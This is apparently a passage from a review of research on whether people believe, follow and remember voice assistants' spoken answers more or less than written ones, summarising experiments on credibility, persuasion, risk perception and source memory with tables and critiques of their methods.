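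*Not-so Easy Listening*, a set of fifteen experiments on voice shopping, addresses that question more directly. Shoppers who heard the options were less able to tell them apart than shoppers who saw them. They chose the recommended item more often, as in the other research, but they also put off choosing more often. These results fit the idea that comparing options by ear is difficult, and that people cope by either taking the suggestion or postponing the decision. A tendency to follow the voice's advice would not explain the delays by itself, since someone who postpones a purchase isn't following that advice.

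In *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behavior*, Flavián, Akdim and Casaló (2023) measured belief and behaviour. In their first study, 130 American users of voice assistants read or heard a very positive recommendation for a suitcase or a restaurant. Those who heard it found it more credible than those who read it (a standardised coefficient of 0.26). Hearing it did not directly make it seem more useful, although people who found it credible also tended to find it useful.

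The researchers conclude that voice raises people's intention to buy through its effects on credibility and usefulness. Their own correlations make this look doubtful. Across the whole sample, hearing the recommendation had almost no correlation with intending to buy (0.02) or intending to recommend the product to others (−0.05). Some other effect of the voice seems to have offset whatever it gained through credibility.

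In the second study, 401 people made choices instead of stating intentions. Hearing the recommendation rather than reading it multiplied the odds of buying by 1.60. In the model, about 14% of people would book the restaurant after reading a review under a woman's name, compared with about 20% after hearing a female voice. The odds of recommending the product rose by a factor of 1.46, though this was only marginally significant (p < .1).

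Flavián and colleagues compared an online review written by another customer with a spoken version from a voice assistant, so the source changed along with the modality. People may trust an assistant more than an anonymous reviewer, or suspect reviewers of being paid. The 1.60 therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from speech.

### Risks that sound smaller

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modality Influences Risk Perception*, took more care to keep the source constant. Listeners heard descriptions recorded by a human speaker with a standard Midwestern accent, while readers saw them as text. Both groups saw the same photograph of the speaker and heard the same person give the general instructions, so only the descriptions differed in modality.

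Participants heard or read descriptions of the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as a nanoplastic bottle and vaccine strips. They then rated each technology's risks and benefits from 1 to 9. Across three studies with 984 people in total, listeners saw less risk and more benefit than readers.

| Average ratings | Risk, heard | Risk, read | Benefit, heard | Benefit, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
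| Study 1 (202 people) | 5.21 | 5.57 | 7.58 | 7.19 |
| Study 2 (389 people) | 5.48 | 5.82 | 7.51 | 7.32 |
| Study 3, new technologies (393 people) | 5.79 | 6.37 | 7.07 | 6.67 |
| Study 3, familiar technologies (same people) | 7.28 | 7.31 | 7.35 | 7.37 |

In the last row, it made no difference whether people heard or read the description of nuclear energy, pesticides or genetically modified food. The researchers had predicted a weaker effect for these technologies, reasoning that people already have settled feelings about them. They preregistered this third study, which makes the contrast between new and familiar technologies more convincing.

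For new technologies, the effect is small but can change how people weigh benefits against risks. In the third study, readers rated benefits 0.30 points above risks, while listeners rated them 1.28 points above. Geipel and colleagues found no consistent difference in how well the groups recognised what the descriptions had said, so listeners did not simply miss the disadvantages.

None of the ratings was right or wrong, so a more favorable view is not necessarily a mistake. The studies also did not measure whether participants believed the descriptions. They do suggest that the voice may matter most on subjects where people have no opinion yet, which are often the subjects they ask an assistant about. Whether the same limit applies to credibility would be worth testing.

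### Changing an answer on advice

A quiz comes closer to ordinary use of an assistant, because the questions have correct answers. In *Trust Me on This One*, Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) gave people a general knowledge quiz with a virtual assistant that communicated through text, a robotic voice or a humanlike voice. Its advice was meant to influence their final answers, and the researchers counted how often people changed their minds. The researchers faked the AI and deliberately made some of its advice vague.

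People went along with the human voice significantly more often than with text. The finding is specific to a voice that sounded human, whereas Mariadassou and colleagues found that an automated voice was enough. The tasks differ too much to say which result is more typical. Little is at stake when someone picks a suitcase on a machine's suggestion, but someone who gives up a quiz answer has to decide that the machine knows better. The human voice is probably the better comparison for current assistants, since companies now design assistants to sound like people.

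Schreuter and colleagues modelled their study on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had. Asch's participants may have known better but wanted to fit in. Someone alone with a quiz assistant has less reason to pretend, so a changed answer is more likely to reflect a changed belief, although it is still a measure of conformity rather than a credibility rating.

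Evidence on persuasion is thinner. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 conference talk by Ischen and colleagues, "Is voice really persuasive?", for the finding that people did more cognitive processing with a voice-activated assistant than with a text-based one. One would expect the opposite if listeners believed more because they were thinking less. But the extra processing could also mean that speech takes more effort to follow, which would leave less effort for checking the content.

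### Live assistants and simulated listeners

Nearly all the voices in these experiments were recordings or synthetic speech played from a file, so listeners couldn't interrupt or ask for a source. Asking follow-up questions might make listeners more critical, or a fluent conversation might make them more trusting, but we can't tell which from experiments that used recordings.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) examines whether people come to prefer AI as a partner for personal conversations. Participants talked to ChatGPT every day through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. These groups would suit a test of credibility, but the paper treats modality as irrelevant to its main question and does not compare how much people believed the same facts when they heard or read them.

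Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, studied belief in AI-generated speech but did not compare it with a written version. Sixty people listened to the same AI-generated educational podcast and received different information about its origin. Those who knew that it was AI-generated felt significantly less need to check the facts. The sample was small and there was only one podcast, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

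*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) compares spoken and written explanations of an AI system's decisions using 360 computer-generated data points and no human participants. There were 30 points for each combination of medium (voice or text), explanation style (three) and subject area (two). The paper reports that spoken explanations lead to better-calibrated trust than written ones, which appears to contradict the finding that listeners trust too easily.

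The researchers define calibration error as the average distance between a user's trust and the probability that the system is right. If the system is right 80% of the time, raising trust from 60% to 70% with voice reduces the error from 20 points to 10, but raising it from 80% to 90% increases the error from zero to 10. The same increase in trust can therefore improve or worsen calibration, depending on where people start, and in a simulation the researchers choose the starting point.

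The paper is also inconsistent about how voice affects trust. In describing their method, Rajhans and Khawarey say that spoken explanations may raise trust without making the system more accurate, producing modest over-trust. In their results, they present greater trust in the voice as better calibration. They call for tests with real users. Until someone runs those tests, the simulation's results are a hypothesis about listeners and don't count as evidence against experiments in which people rated actual answers.

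The table lists the comparisons between hearing and reading that used human participants. The effect sizes are on different scales, so they can't be ranked. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for.

| Study | Design | Comparison | Effect of hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaiser and Utz, experiment 1 | 399 people, six answers each | Smart-speaker audio or search result | Credibility d = 0.26; discernment 0.21 points lower |
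| Gaiser and Utz, experiment 2 | 398 people, same answers | Same | Credibility d = 0.25; discernment 0.19 points lower |
| Mariadassou and colleagues, choices | Three studies: 396, 724 and 778 people | Spoken or written recommendation | Followed more often; regression coefficients 0.63, 1.10 and 0.38 |
| Mariadassou and colleagues, headlines | 592 people | Spoken or written headlines | No significant difference in belief |
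| *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* | Five experiments, 6,103 people | Spoken or written recommendation | Followed more often |
| *Not-so Easy Listening* | Fifteen experiments | Spoken or written shopping options | Recommended item chosen more often; choice postponed more often |
| Flavián and colleagues, study 1 | 130 people | Voice assistant or written customer review | Credibility coefficient 0.26; no direct effect on usefulness |
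| Flavián and colleagues, study 2 | 401 people | Same | Odds of buying × 1.60; odds of recommending × 1.46 (p < .1) |
| Geipel and colleagues, new technologies | Three studies, 984 people | Recorded speaker or written description | Benefits further ahead of risks; ηp² = 0.02, 0.013 and 0.03 |
| Geipel and colleagues, familiar technologies | 393 people | Same | No difference |
| Schreuter and colleagues | Quiz with three kinds of assistant | Humanlike voice or text | Answers changed significantly more often |

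## Why hearing an answer changes how it is judged

Hearing an answer differs from reading it in several ways. Listeners hear the words only once, and as part of a conversation, where people usually assume the other party is telling the truth. A voice can create social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. Every voice also has an accent, a manner and a degree of confidence. Any of these differences might explain why listeners in Gaiser and Utz's research believed false answers more than readers did.

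### A page, a typing chatbot and a voice

Gaiser and Utz compared a voice with a search result, which varied both whether people heard the answer and whether it came in a conversation. To separate the two, *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) used three groups. One read what looked like Wikipedia pages. Another watched screen recordings in which someone asked ChatGPT a question and it typed its answer. The third watched videos in which someone asked Alexa a question and it answered aloud. The answers had the same content in all three groups.

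The typing chatbot uses written text like the encyclopedia, but presents it as a conversation like the voice assistant. If people are worse at spotting errors because they are listening, those who watched the chatbot should do as well as those who read the encyclopedia page. If conversation is the cause, they should do as badly as those who listened to the voice assistant.

The first experiment had 556 participants in the UK. Each received six answers on general knowledge, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died when the Titanic sank. Half the answers were accurate, and the rest contained two to four errors each. Some errors were contradictions that people could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises when meeting a wolf to avoid being noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

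For the second experiment, with 666 new people, the researchers dropped two questions. They dropped the one about wolves because people had found its answers less credible than the others, and the one about the number of bones in the body because those who watched the chatbot or heard the voice had rated the wrong answer slightly above the right one. The researchers also removed the brands for half the participants, who saw or heard a generic encyclopedia, chatbot or voice assistant.

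In both experiments, people rated the voice assistant's answers as more credible than the encyclopedia's. The table compares the groups' discernment.

| Comparison of discernment | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia page | Voice worse (p < .001) | Voice worse (p = .008) |
| Voice and typing chatbot | Voice worse (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .665) |
| Typing chatbot and encyclopedia page | No significant difference (p = .212) | Chatbot worse (p = .029) |

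Taken alone, the first experiment suggests that listening is the cause, and the second suggests that conversation is. Anderl and colleagues conclude that both matter, which would put the typing chatbot between the voice and the page. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that a voice does worse than a page. If the chatbot does fall in the middle, chance could easily make it look more like the voice in one experiment and more like the page in the other. The same pattern could also appear if only one of the two causes were real. The only comparison that held up in both experiments, between the voice and the page, changes listening and conversation together.

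The chatbot's words also appeared one after another at a speed the viewer didn't choose, while the encyclopedia's readers had the whole text from the start. Some of the apparent effect of conversation may therefore come from watching the text appear gradually.

Branding made no difference to the ratings or to the gap between the groups. This eases the earlier doubt about people's familiarity with Alexa, because the generic assistant had the same advantage.

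Participants also rated how trustworthy they found each kind of source in general. They rated encyclopedias highest and voice assistants and chatbots lower, with no significant difference between the latter two. Yet they had found the specific answers more credible when the assistant or the chatbot gave them.

The paper describes the credibility scale as having seven points in one place and five in another, so its averages are hard to compare with Gaiser and Utz's, but standardised differences avoid the problem. In the first experiment, the voice was rated more credible than the typing chatbot (d = 0.31), a slightly larger difference than in Gaiser and Utz's experiments. The voice's advantage over the encyclopedia was larger.

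All the participants watched exchanges instead of taking part in them. Anderl and colleagues did not test whether the effect of conversation is stronger when people ask their own questions, but they expect it to be, because social presence may grow as people get used to an assistant.

### What participants said about the experience

After the last answer, Anderl and colleagues asked participants about four things that might explain the results, including processing fluency, which is how easy a message feels to take in. Each cell below gives the average for experiment 1, then experiment 2. Mental effort is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other ratings are out of 7.

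| | Voice | Typing chatbot | Encyclopedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | 5.61, 5.45 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.97, 5.90 |
| Mental effort | 86.9, 77.5 | 85.1, 75.2 | 85.9, 72.8 |
| Social presence | 3.41, 3.26 | 3.72, 3.53 | 2.49, 2.56 |
| Enjoyment | 4.60, 4.32 | 4.96, 4.99 | 5.24, 4.53 |

People tend to find a message more credible when it is easy to take in. The voice was the hardest to take in, yet people found its answers more credible than the encyclopedia's. Ease of understanding therefore can't explain the voice's advantage, and the difficulty probably made that advantage smaller.

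The researchers had also expected listeners to process the answers less thoroughly than readers, but the groups reported similar mental effort. This is weak evidence against the idea, because a listener may work hard just to keep up with the words, while a reader may put the same effort into checking them.

People felt more social presence with the voice and the chatbot than with the encyclopedia. The chatbot scored slightly higher than the voice, but not significantly so. Social presence might therefore help explain why people believed the assistants more than the encyclopedia, but not why they believed the voice more than the chatbot in the first experiment. The other three measures don't explain that result either, since the voice was less fluent and less enjoyable and took no less effort.

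Anderl and colleagues examined these feelings with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a presentation into separate routes. For two of the feelings, the calculation looks like this:

total effect = direct effect + (change in fluency × its link to credibility) + (change in social presence × its link to credibility).

In the first experiment, the spoken version scored 0.36 points lower than the written version on fluency and 0.92 points higher on social presence. Suppose, using invented figures, that each extra point of fluency was associated with 0.5 points more credibility, and each extra point of social presence with 0.2. The effect through fluency would be −0.36 × 0.5 = −0.18, and the effect through social presence would be 0.92 × 0.2 ≈ +0.18. These would almost cancel out, so nearly all of the listeners' extra belief would come from the direct effect, which the analysis can't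 explain.

When the researchers compared the page with the voice and the chatbot together, accounting for people's feelings hardly reduced the direct effect. They suggest that the positive and negative effects of those feelings may have cancelled out. When they compared the voice with the chatbot, the voice's advantage grew once they accounted for its lower fluency and enjoyment. In the second experiment, the voice showed an advantage only after this adjustment.

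Even a clear link between social presence and credibility would not have shown that one caused the other. The researchers randomly assigned people to hear or read an answer, so they can attribute the groups' differences in social presence to the presentation, but they did not control how much social presence each person felt. People who give generous ratings may score an assistant highly on both, which would create a link even if neither affected the other.

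The ratings could also have influenced the feelings. Participants described their feelings after rating all the answers, so someone who found the answers convincing might then have decided that the assistant seemed intelligent. To settle this, researchers would have to change the feelings directly. Anderl and colleagues suggest using a hard-to-read font to lower fluency, or a more mechanical voice to lower social presence.

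### Hearing the words only once

A spoken answer is harder to check for consistency than a written one because the listener has to remember the beginning to compare it with the end. Educational psychologists use the term "transient information effect" for the reduction in learning that occurs when information disappears before people can process it adequately (Chen, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*). Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a little new material. The paper gives the example of a beginner solving (a + b)/c = d for a. This is manageable when the equation is written down, but a beginner who only hears it has to remember all the symbols while working out what to do with them.

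The best test of rereading involved no speech. In *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, Elizabeth Schotter, Randy Tran and Keith Rayner had people read sentences on a screen. For some sentences, the computer covered each word as soon as the reader's eyes moved past it, so readers, like listeners, had one chance at every word. They understood these sentences less well than sentences they could reread.

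*Don't Believe What You Read Only Once*, Mikulak's article for the University of California San Diego, reports that the participants were 40 students. Readers normally look back about 10 to 15% of the time, and covering the words harmed understanding of both simple and ambiguous sentences. When students could look back freely, they understood the sentences about equally well whether or not they did. The researchers infer that people look back mainly when they have missed something, and that looking back fills the gap.

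This is good evidence that losing the chance to reread harms comprehension, because nothing else about the sentences changed. But the researchers measured understanding, not belief. Someone who fails to understand an answer could miss an error in it or become more suspicious of it.

Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies of 4,687 people and found no reliable overall difference in comprehension between listening and reading (g = 0.07, where g is a version of Cohen's d and a positive figure favours reading). Readers did slightly better when they could set their own pace (g = 0.13), and clearly better when the test required inferences (g = 0.36). On questions about what the text literally stated, listeners and readers did equally well (g = −0.01).

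That pattern fits the experiments on credibility fairly well. Anyone who hears the advice about the wolf can understand "make loud noises" and "in order not to be noticed", but noticing that the advice makes no sense requires an inference from the two together. Listeners may therefore follow an answer and still miss a contradiction that a reader would catch. This remains a guess about the results, because Anderl and colleagues did not record whether their readers looked back at the text and did not report contradictions separately from plain factual errors.

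The length of the answer should matter too. In *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information*, Leahy and Sweller (2016) gave people spoken or written instructions for interpreting a contour map. Long instructions worked better in writing. The difference disappeared with shorter instructions, and speech worked better when they were shortened further. Listeners could look at the map while they heard the explanation, an advantage most spoken answers lack.

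If transience is the main cause, listeners should be at little disadvantage with an answer as short as the one about rice, because nine words don't need rereading. Anderl and colleagues used longer answers, condensed from encyclopedia articles and similar texts. An experiment that varied the length of true and false answers could test this directly.

### Assuming that a speaker is truthful

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on shared expectations, including that people try to say what is true. Without this expectation, asking for directions would be pointless. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people also apply it to machines that talk or type back, and so trust the machines' answers more than they would trust a page.

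In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people short texts as still images that looked like ChatGPT, Wikipedia or plain text. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness hardly differed between the three. Anderl and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot loses its advantage when people don't see it typing, because it is then less obvious that this is a conversation.

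A simpler explanation is that Huschens and colleagues used texts without any major errors, which people rated highly in every format (the median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups). In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, much of the difference between formats came from how people treated inaccurate answers. If Huschens and colleagues had included some false texts, the ChatGPT images might have had an advantage too.

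*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined how people's reliance on an AI adviser changes over several rounds of questions. In one experiment, some participants discussed each question with the adviser, while others saw only a fixed hint giving its answer. A history of helpful advice did not increase the adviser's influence significantly more in conversation than through hints. The researchers suggest that people were simply learning how reliable the advice was. The experiment concerned written advice and track records, so it doesn't show whether conversation makes people more trusting at the start.

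None of these researchers measured whether participants assumed the assistant was trying to be truthful. The typing chatbot is a test of a conversational format, and Grice's expectation is one possible explanation for why that format might matter.

### Adding a voice to words on a screen

An experiment can separate the effect of a voice from the difficulty of rereading a spoken answer by keeping the text on the screen while the voice speaks. Cohn and colleagues did this with 2,165 people in the United States. Participants put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like an AI system. Half only read the answers, and the other half read them while a synthetic female voice spoke them.

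People who both read and heard the answers rated them as more accurate than people who only read them. Since both groups had the text, the transience of speech can't explain the difference. Better understanding is also an unlikely explanation, because Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*, found that hearing a text while reading it at one's own pace brings no reliable gain in comprehension (g = 0.06).

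The effect was small. The coefficient in Cohn and colleagues' statistical model is 0.1, so the voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 11% or 22%, depending on how the researchers coded the two groups. The effect is also less certain than it appears in the paper. The paper lists the standard error, a measure of the estimate's precision, as 0.0042, but it is 0.03 and 0.04 in the matching models for perceived risk and for checking, which used the same people and design. With an error of that size, the coefficient would be about 2.5 to 3.3 times its standard error instead of the 23 times in the paper, which is still statistically significant but by a much smaller margin.

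The voice had no significant overall effect on the other measures of trust: how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, and whether they would check the answer elsewhere. The experiment also did not vary whether the answers were true, so it can't show whether a voice makes people worse at spotting errors when they have the text in front of them.

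Cohn and colleagues expected the voice to work by making the system seem more human. The voice raised ratings of how lifelike, natural and competent the system seemed, but by less than one point on a scale that runs to 25. People who rated the system higher on that scale also found it more trustworthy. This link has the same weakness as Anderl and colleagues' mediation analysis, because the experimenters did not control how human the system seemed to each person.

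They also varied whether the system introduced its answers with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Using "I" made no difference to how human the system seemed. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" suggests an expert in answers about medicine and a personal opinion in answers about careers. The study compared several ratings across five subjects, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

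A text chatbot can also create social presence. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), people felt more of it from a chatbot that complimented them (4.10) than from a neutral one (3.56), and those who felt more of it also reported more trust. This supports the idea that social presence can build trust, but it also means any advantage of speech over a friendly text chatbot probably has another cause.

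A voice can make an assistant less persuasive. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo (2020) asked 180 people to imagine getting advice on which chocolate to buy for a dinner party. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.63 when they read it on a phone, 4.47 when they heard it from a phone and 3.97 when they heard it from a smart speaker. Only the difference between the text and the smart speaker was significant.

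The device may have mattered more than the voice. People worried more about security with the smart speaker than with the talking phone, although both spoke the advice aloud. Someone who suspects a speaker of listening in may be wary of its shopping advice. The result is about willingness to buy, and people may react differently to a factual answer that nobody seems to profit from.

Voorveld and Araujo also gave some of the assistants a human name, Charlie. People liked the recommended brand more when the assistant was called Charlie (4.44) than when it had no name (4.11). The name contained no information about the chocolate, so this is fairly direct evidence that a small human detail can affect how people receive advice.

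### Accent, personality and confidence

The experiments so far compare having a voice with having none, but voices also differ from one another. In a study by Torre and colleagues, cited by Cohn and colleagues, people invested more money with an artificial partner when it had a standard southern British accent than when it had a regional one, such as Liverpool's or Birmingham's. This happened only when the partner gave good returns, so the accent did not make up for poor performance.

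Accent may also affect how well people spot errors. At the University of California, Davis, 199 students who were native speakers of American English heard accurate and inaccurate answers in synthetic American and British voices, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 100. They rated accurate answers 12.0 points higher than inaccurate ones when the voice was American, but only 8.1 points higher when it was British.

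Students who rarely or never used voice assistants rated answers in a British accent as 3.7 points more accurate than answers in an American one. Regular users did not rate the two accents differently. Perhaps regular users judge an assistant by their experience of assistants, while newcomers rely on their impressions of human speakers.

The finding about errors needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The students also rated how believable and authentic the answers were, and the accent did not change the gap between accurate and inaccurate answers on those ratings. The experiment used only eight questions. Everyone listened to the answers, so it can't show whether either accent did worse than text.

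Studies of personality are harder to reconcile. *Personalised Chats with Voice Assistants* cites research by Braun and colleagues in which drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched their own. A voice with a matching personality might also make false information more convincing.

An experiment with 401 people produced nearly the opposite result. In *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023), Eugene Cho Snyder and colleagues had a voice assistant give people misinformation about COVID-19, varying its pitch, speed and volume to make it sound extroverted or introverted. Some participants chose the assistant's voice, others were assigned one at random, and a third group believed that the system had matched a voice to their personality, although that voice was also random.

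After hearing the misinformation, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said they would get the vaccine. According to NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, 25 of the 41 had heard a voice with a personality similar to their own. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people listen more carefully to a voice like theirs and so notice that it is trying to persuade them. He had expected the reverse, and wants others to repeat the study before anyone applies the findings.

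His caution seems right. All three groups heard misinformation, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their minds without it. The figure of 25 out of 41 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 108 heard a similar voice. The results were mixed, too, because among people who chose the voice they heard, those who felt it resembled their own found it more credible.

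How confident a voice sounds may matter more than its accent or personality, because assistants often state wrong answers as firmly as right ones. Cohn and colleagues recommend adding audible signs of uncertainty when an answer may be wrong, but none of the studies here, including theirs, varied how confident the voice sounded.

### Causes tested and causes inferred

In the table, a cause counts as tested only where researchers changed it themselves and compared the results.

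| Possible cause | What researchers changed | What happened | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to reread | Covered words after one reading | Comprehension fell | That this makes false answers more credible |
| Conversation | Replaced a page with a typing chatbot | Discernment fell in one of two experiments | That people assume the assistant is truthful |
| A voice | Added speech to text on a screen | Ratings of accuracy rose slightly | That the voice works by seeming human |
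| Social presence | Nothing directly; a voice, typing and compliments each raised it | People who felt more of it were more trusting | That social presence caused the trust |
| Processing fluency | Nothing directly; speech lowered it | People who found answers easier to take in believed them more | That low fluency held the voice's advantage back |
| Accent | British or American voice | Errors stood out less in a British voice, on one of three ratings | That prestige is the reason |
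| Matched personality | Told people the voice matched them, or let them choose it | Results conflict | That similarity makes people listen more carefully |
| Vocal confidence | Nothing | No result | Any effect at all |

The strongest evidence is for a modest effect of the voice itself, which Cohn and colleagues found even when people had the words in front of them. The transience of speech is also a reasonable explanation, but it rests on two findings that nobody has yet connected. People understand less when they can't look back, and listeners are worse than readers at spotting errors. A direct test would give everyone the same spoken answers, some of them false, and show a transcript to only half the listeners. If those with the transcript caught more errors, being unable to reread would be at least part of the reason listeners miss them.

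## How well people remember the source of what they heard

A week after asking a voice assistant about rice, a person may remember the answer but not where it came from. Memory experiments suggest that hearing a fact instead of reading it does little in itself to weaken memory of its source. People have more trouble remembering which source a fact came from when the sources are similar, and an assistant that reads claims from many publishers in one voice makes them sound alike.

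This evidence is indirect because the experiments below used word lists, word pairs and an overheard conversation, and none tested whether people could recall a publisher that an assistant had named. Gaiser and Utz collected recall data in their credibility research but left them out of their article. The closest evidence from everyday life is a 2018 survey of people who listened to the news on smart speakers.

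### How people work out where a memory came from

The psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the source monitoring framework in 1993. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains the framework's central idea, which is that people have to infer the source of a memory because memories carry no label giving it. They infer it from what the memory contains, such as sounds and images, the time and place, feelings, and traces of their own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it was on the radio, not television.

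People usually make this inference quickly and without effort, but they can also reason about it. An old train ticket can confirm their memory of a journey, or they may doubt the memory because a companion remembers the journey differently. The person in Leeds might reason that they ask about food only while cooking, so the figure for rice must have come from the assistant in the kitchen.

People can infer the wrong source for a memory when memories from different sources have similar contents. Garrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. Participants were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice instead of their own.

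*Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* summarises research which found that people have more trouble remembering where a fact came from than remembering the fact. Poor attention while learning also harms memory for the source more than recognition of the fact. People often talk to an assistant because their hands or eyes are busy, so they may take in an answer such as "one day" and little else.

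### One voice for every publisher

Johnson and colleagues were not writing about voice assistants, but their framework suggests what listeners will remember about an assistant's sources. Suppose an assistant gives advice from the Food Standards Agency on Monday, the USDA on Tuesday and Chowhound on Wednesday, naming the publisher each time. The voice should help the listener remember hearing the advice from the assistant rather than from a friend or a radio presenter, but not which publisher made which claim, because the voice was the same each day.

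A web page gives its reader more cues to the source than speech does. The reader may remember something of the publisher's logo, colours and layout, and any of these could help identify the source after the reader has forgotten the name. A listener hears the publisher's name once, in a few words, and has to connect it with the claim. If the listener forgets that connection, little else they remember could show where the claim came from.

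Text chatbots have some of the same problem, since their answers look much alike whichever publisher they draw on. Readers see the publishers' own pages only if they open the links. The framework therefore gives a stronger reason to expect listeners to remember sources less well than people who read web pages, and a weaker one to expect them to do worse than people who read a chatbot's answers.

People who can't remember a source may guess a plausible one. For example, a listener might assume that advice on food safety came from a food safety agency. A correct guess will look the same as a memory, but if the advice came from Chowhound, a food website, the listener will have given it the authority of a regulator.

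### Telling memory from guesswork

The share of sources that people identify correctly is a poor measure of how many they remember, because correct answers can be guesses. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of claims from an agency and a food website. A listener recognises every claim, remembers the source of 40% of them and guesses the rest. About half of the guesses will be right, so the listener will identify the correct source for about 70% of the claims.

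| | Agency's claims | Website's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Source remembered | 40% | 40% |
| Correct guesses, if guesses are even | 30% | 30% |
| Score | 70% | 70% |
| Correct guesses, if 80% favour the agency | 48% | 12% |
| Score | 88% | 52% |

A listener who remembers the source of 40% of claims, and guesses evenly between an agency and a website for the rest, will get half of those guesses right and score 70%. If 80% of the guesses favour the agency, the listener will score 88% on the agency's claims and 52% on the website's, with no change in memory. A researcher who tested only the agency's claims would therefore greatly overestimate how well people remember sources.

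The listener credits the agency with 88% of its own claims, but also with 48% of the website's. The difference, 40 points, is the share of sources that the listener actually remembers.

In a real test, people also fail to recognise some of the claims. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, use a multinomial model, which explains people's answers through a series of probabilities:

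- D is the probability of recognising an item from the study phase, or of detecting that a new item is new.
- d is the probability of remembering the source of an item one has recognised.
- b is the probability of guessing that an item is old when one doesn't know.
- g is the probability of guessing source A instead of source B.

For an item that really came from source A, the probability of answering "A" is

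D × d + D × (1 − d) × g + (1 − D) × b × g.

The first part covers people who recognise the item and remember its source. The second covers people who recognise it but guess the source, and the last covers people who guess both that it is old and that it came from A. With D = 1, d = 0.4 and g = 0.8, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, as in the example.

The probability of wrongly answering "B" is D × (1 − d) × (1 − g) + (1 − D) × b × (1 − g). For a new item, the probability of answering "A" is (1 − D) × b × g. Nobody can remember a source for a new item, so these answers show how people guess. Researchers count how often people give each answer and find the values of D, d, b and g that best fit the counts.

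The same method would work for a spoken assistant. One voice could read out claims from two named publishers, and listeners could later sort those claims, mixed with new ones, by publisher. Another group could read the same claims and take the same test. A lower d among listeners would show that hearing the claims led to worse memory for their source than reading them did, regardless of how people guessed.

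### Speakers who resemble each other

Symeonidou and Kuhlmann tested how much the resemblance between two sources matters. They had 146 students listen to 70 words and try to remember each word and its speaker. Some students heard a man called Jakob and a woman called Susanne, and others heard two men called Jakob and Johan. After three minutes of arithmetic, the students saw the words in print, mixed with 35 new ones, and marked each word as one speaker's, the other's, or "new".

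These are the estimates for students who had heard each word once. The last column comes from putting the estimates into the formula above.

| Speakers | Recognising a word (D) | Remembering its speaker (d) | Jakob's words credited to Jakob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | 0.48 | 0.82 | 56% |
| Two men | 0.40 | 0.42 | 42% |

When both speakers were men, students were about half as likely to remember who had said a word they recognised. The difference looks much smaller in the raw percentages because they include guesses and words the students didn't recognise.

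The speakers' photographs and on-screen names changed along with their voices, and the two men had similar faces and names. The experiment therefore shows the effect of similar sources in general, but not how much of the loss came from the sound.

In a second test, the students heard each word in both voices before answering. For the two men, d rose from 0.42 to 0.65, so the students had stored more about the speakers than they could retrieve from a printed word. Other students had heard each word twice in a row during the study phase. Their d was only slightly higher on the printed test (0.48), but it rose to 0.86 when they heard the voices again.

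An assistant's voice can't help in this way, because hearing it again reminds listeners of the assistant, not the publisher. But publishers' names could be easier to tell apart than two young men's voices, since names like "Food Standards Agency" and "Chowhound" have little in common. These results give reason to expect that a shared voice harms memory for publishers, but they can't show by how much.

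### Confusing what one heard with what one thought

Garrison and colleagues directly compared hearing with seeing in an experiment with 45 participants aged 18 to 35. Participants studied familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", either through headphones or on a screen. Some pairs were complete, while others stopped after "Laurel and", followed by a silence or three dots, and participants had to supply the missing word. They then said the whole pair aloud or in their heads.

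After every 24 pairs, participants got the first word of each pair again and decided whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it or not encountered it before. This tests reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring in which people distinguish what they perceived from what they thought. The researchers measured how often participants correctly identified the origin of the words they recognised.

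People remembered the source of words the experiment had presented almost equally well whether they had heard or read them (Cohen's d = 0.10). For words they had supplied themselves, accuracy was much lower in the listening condition than in the reading condition (d = 1.11). The researchers had expected a difference because a word in one's head resembles a spoken word more than a printed one, so participants could later mistake their own inner speech for something they had heard.

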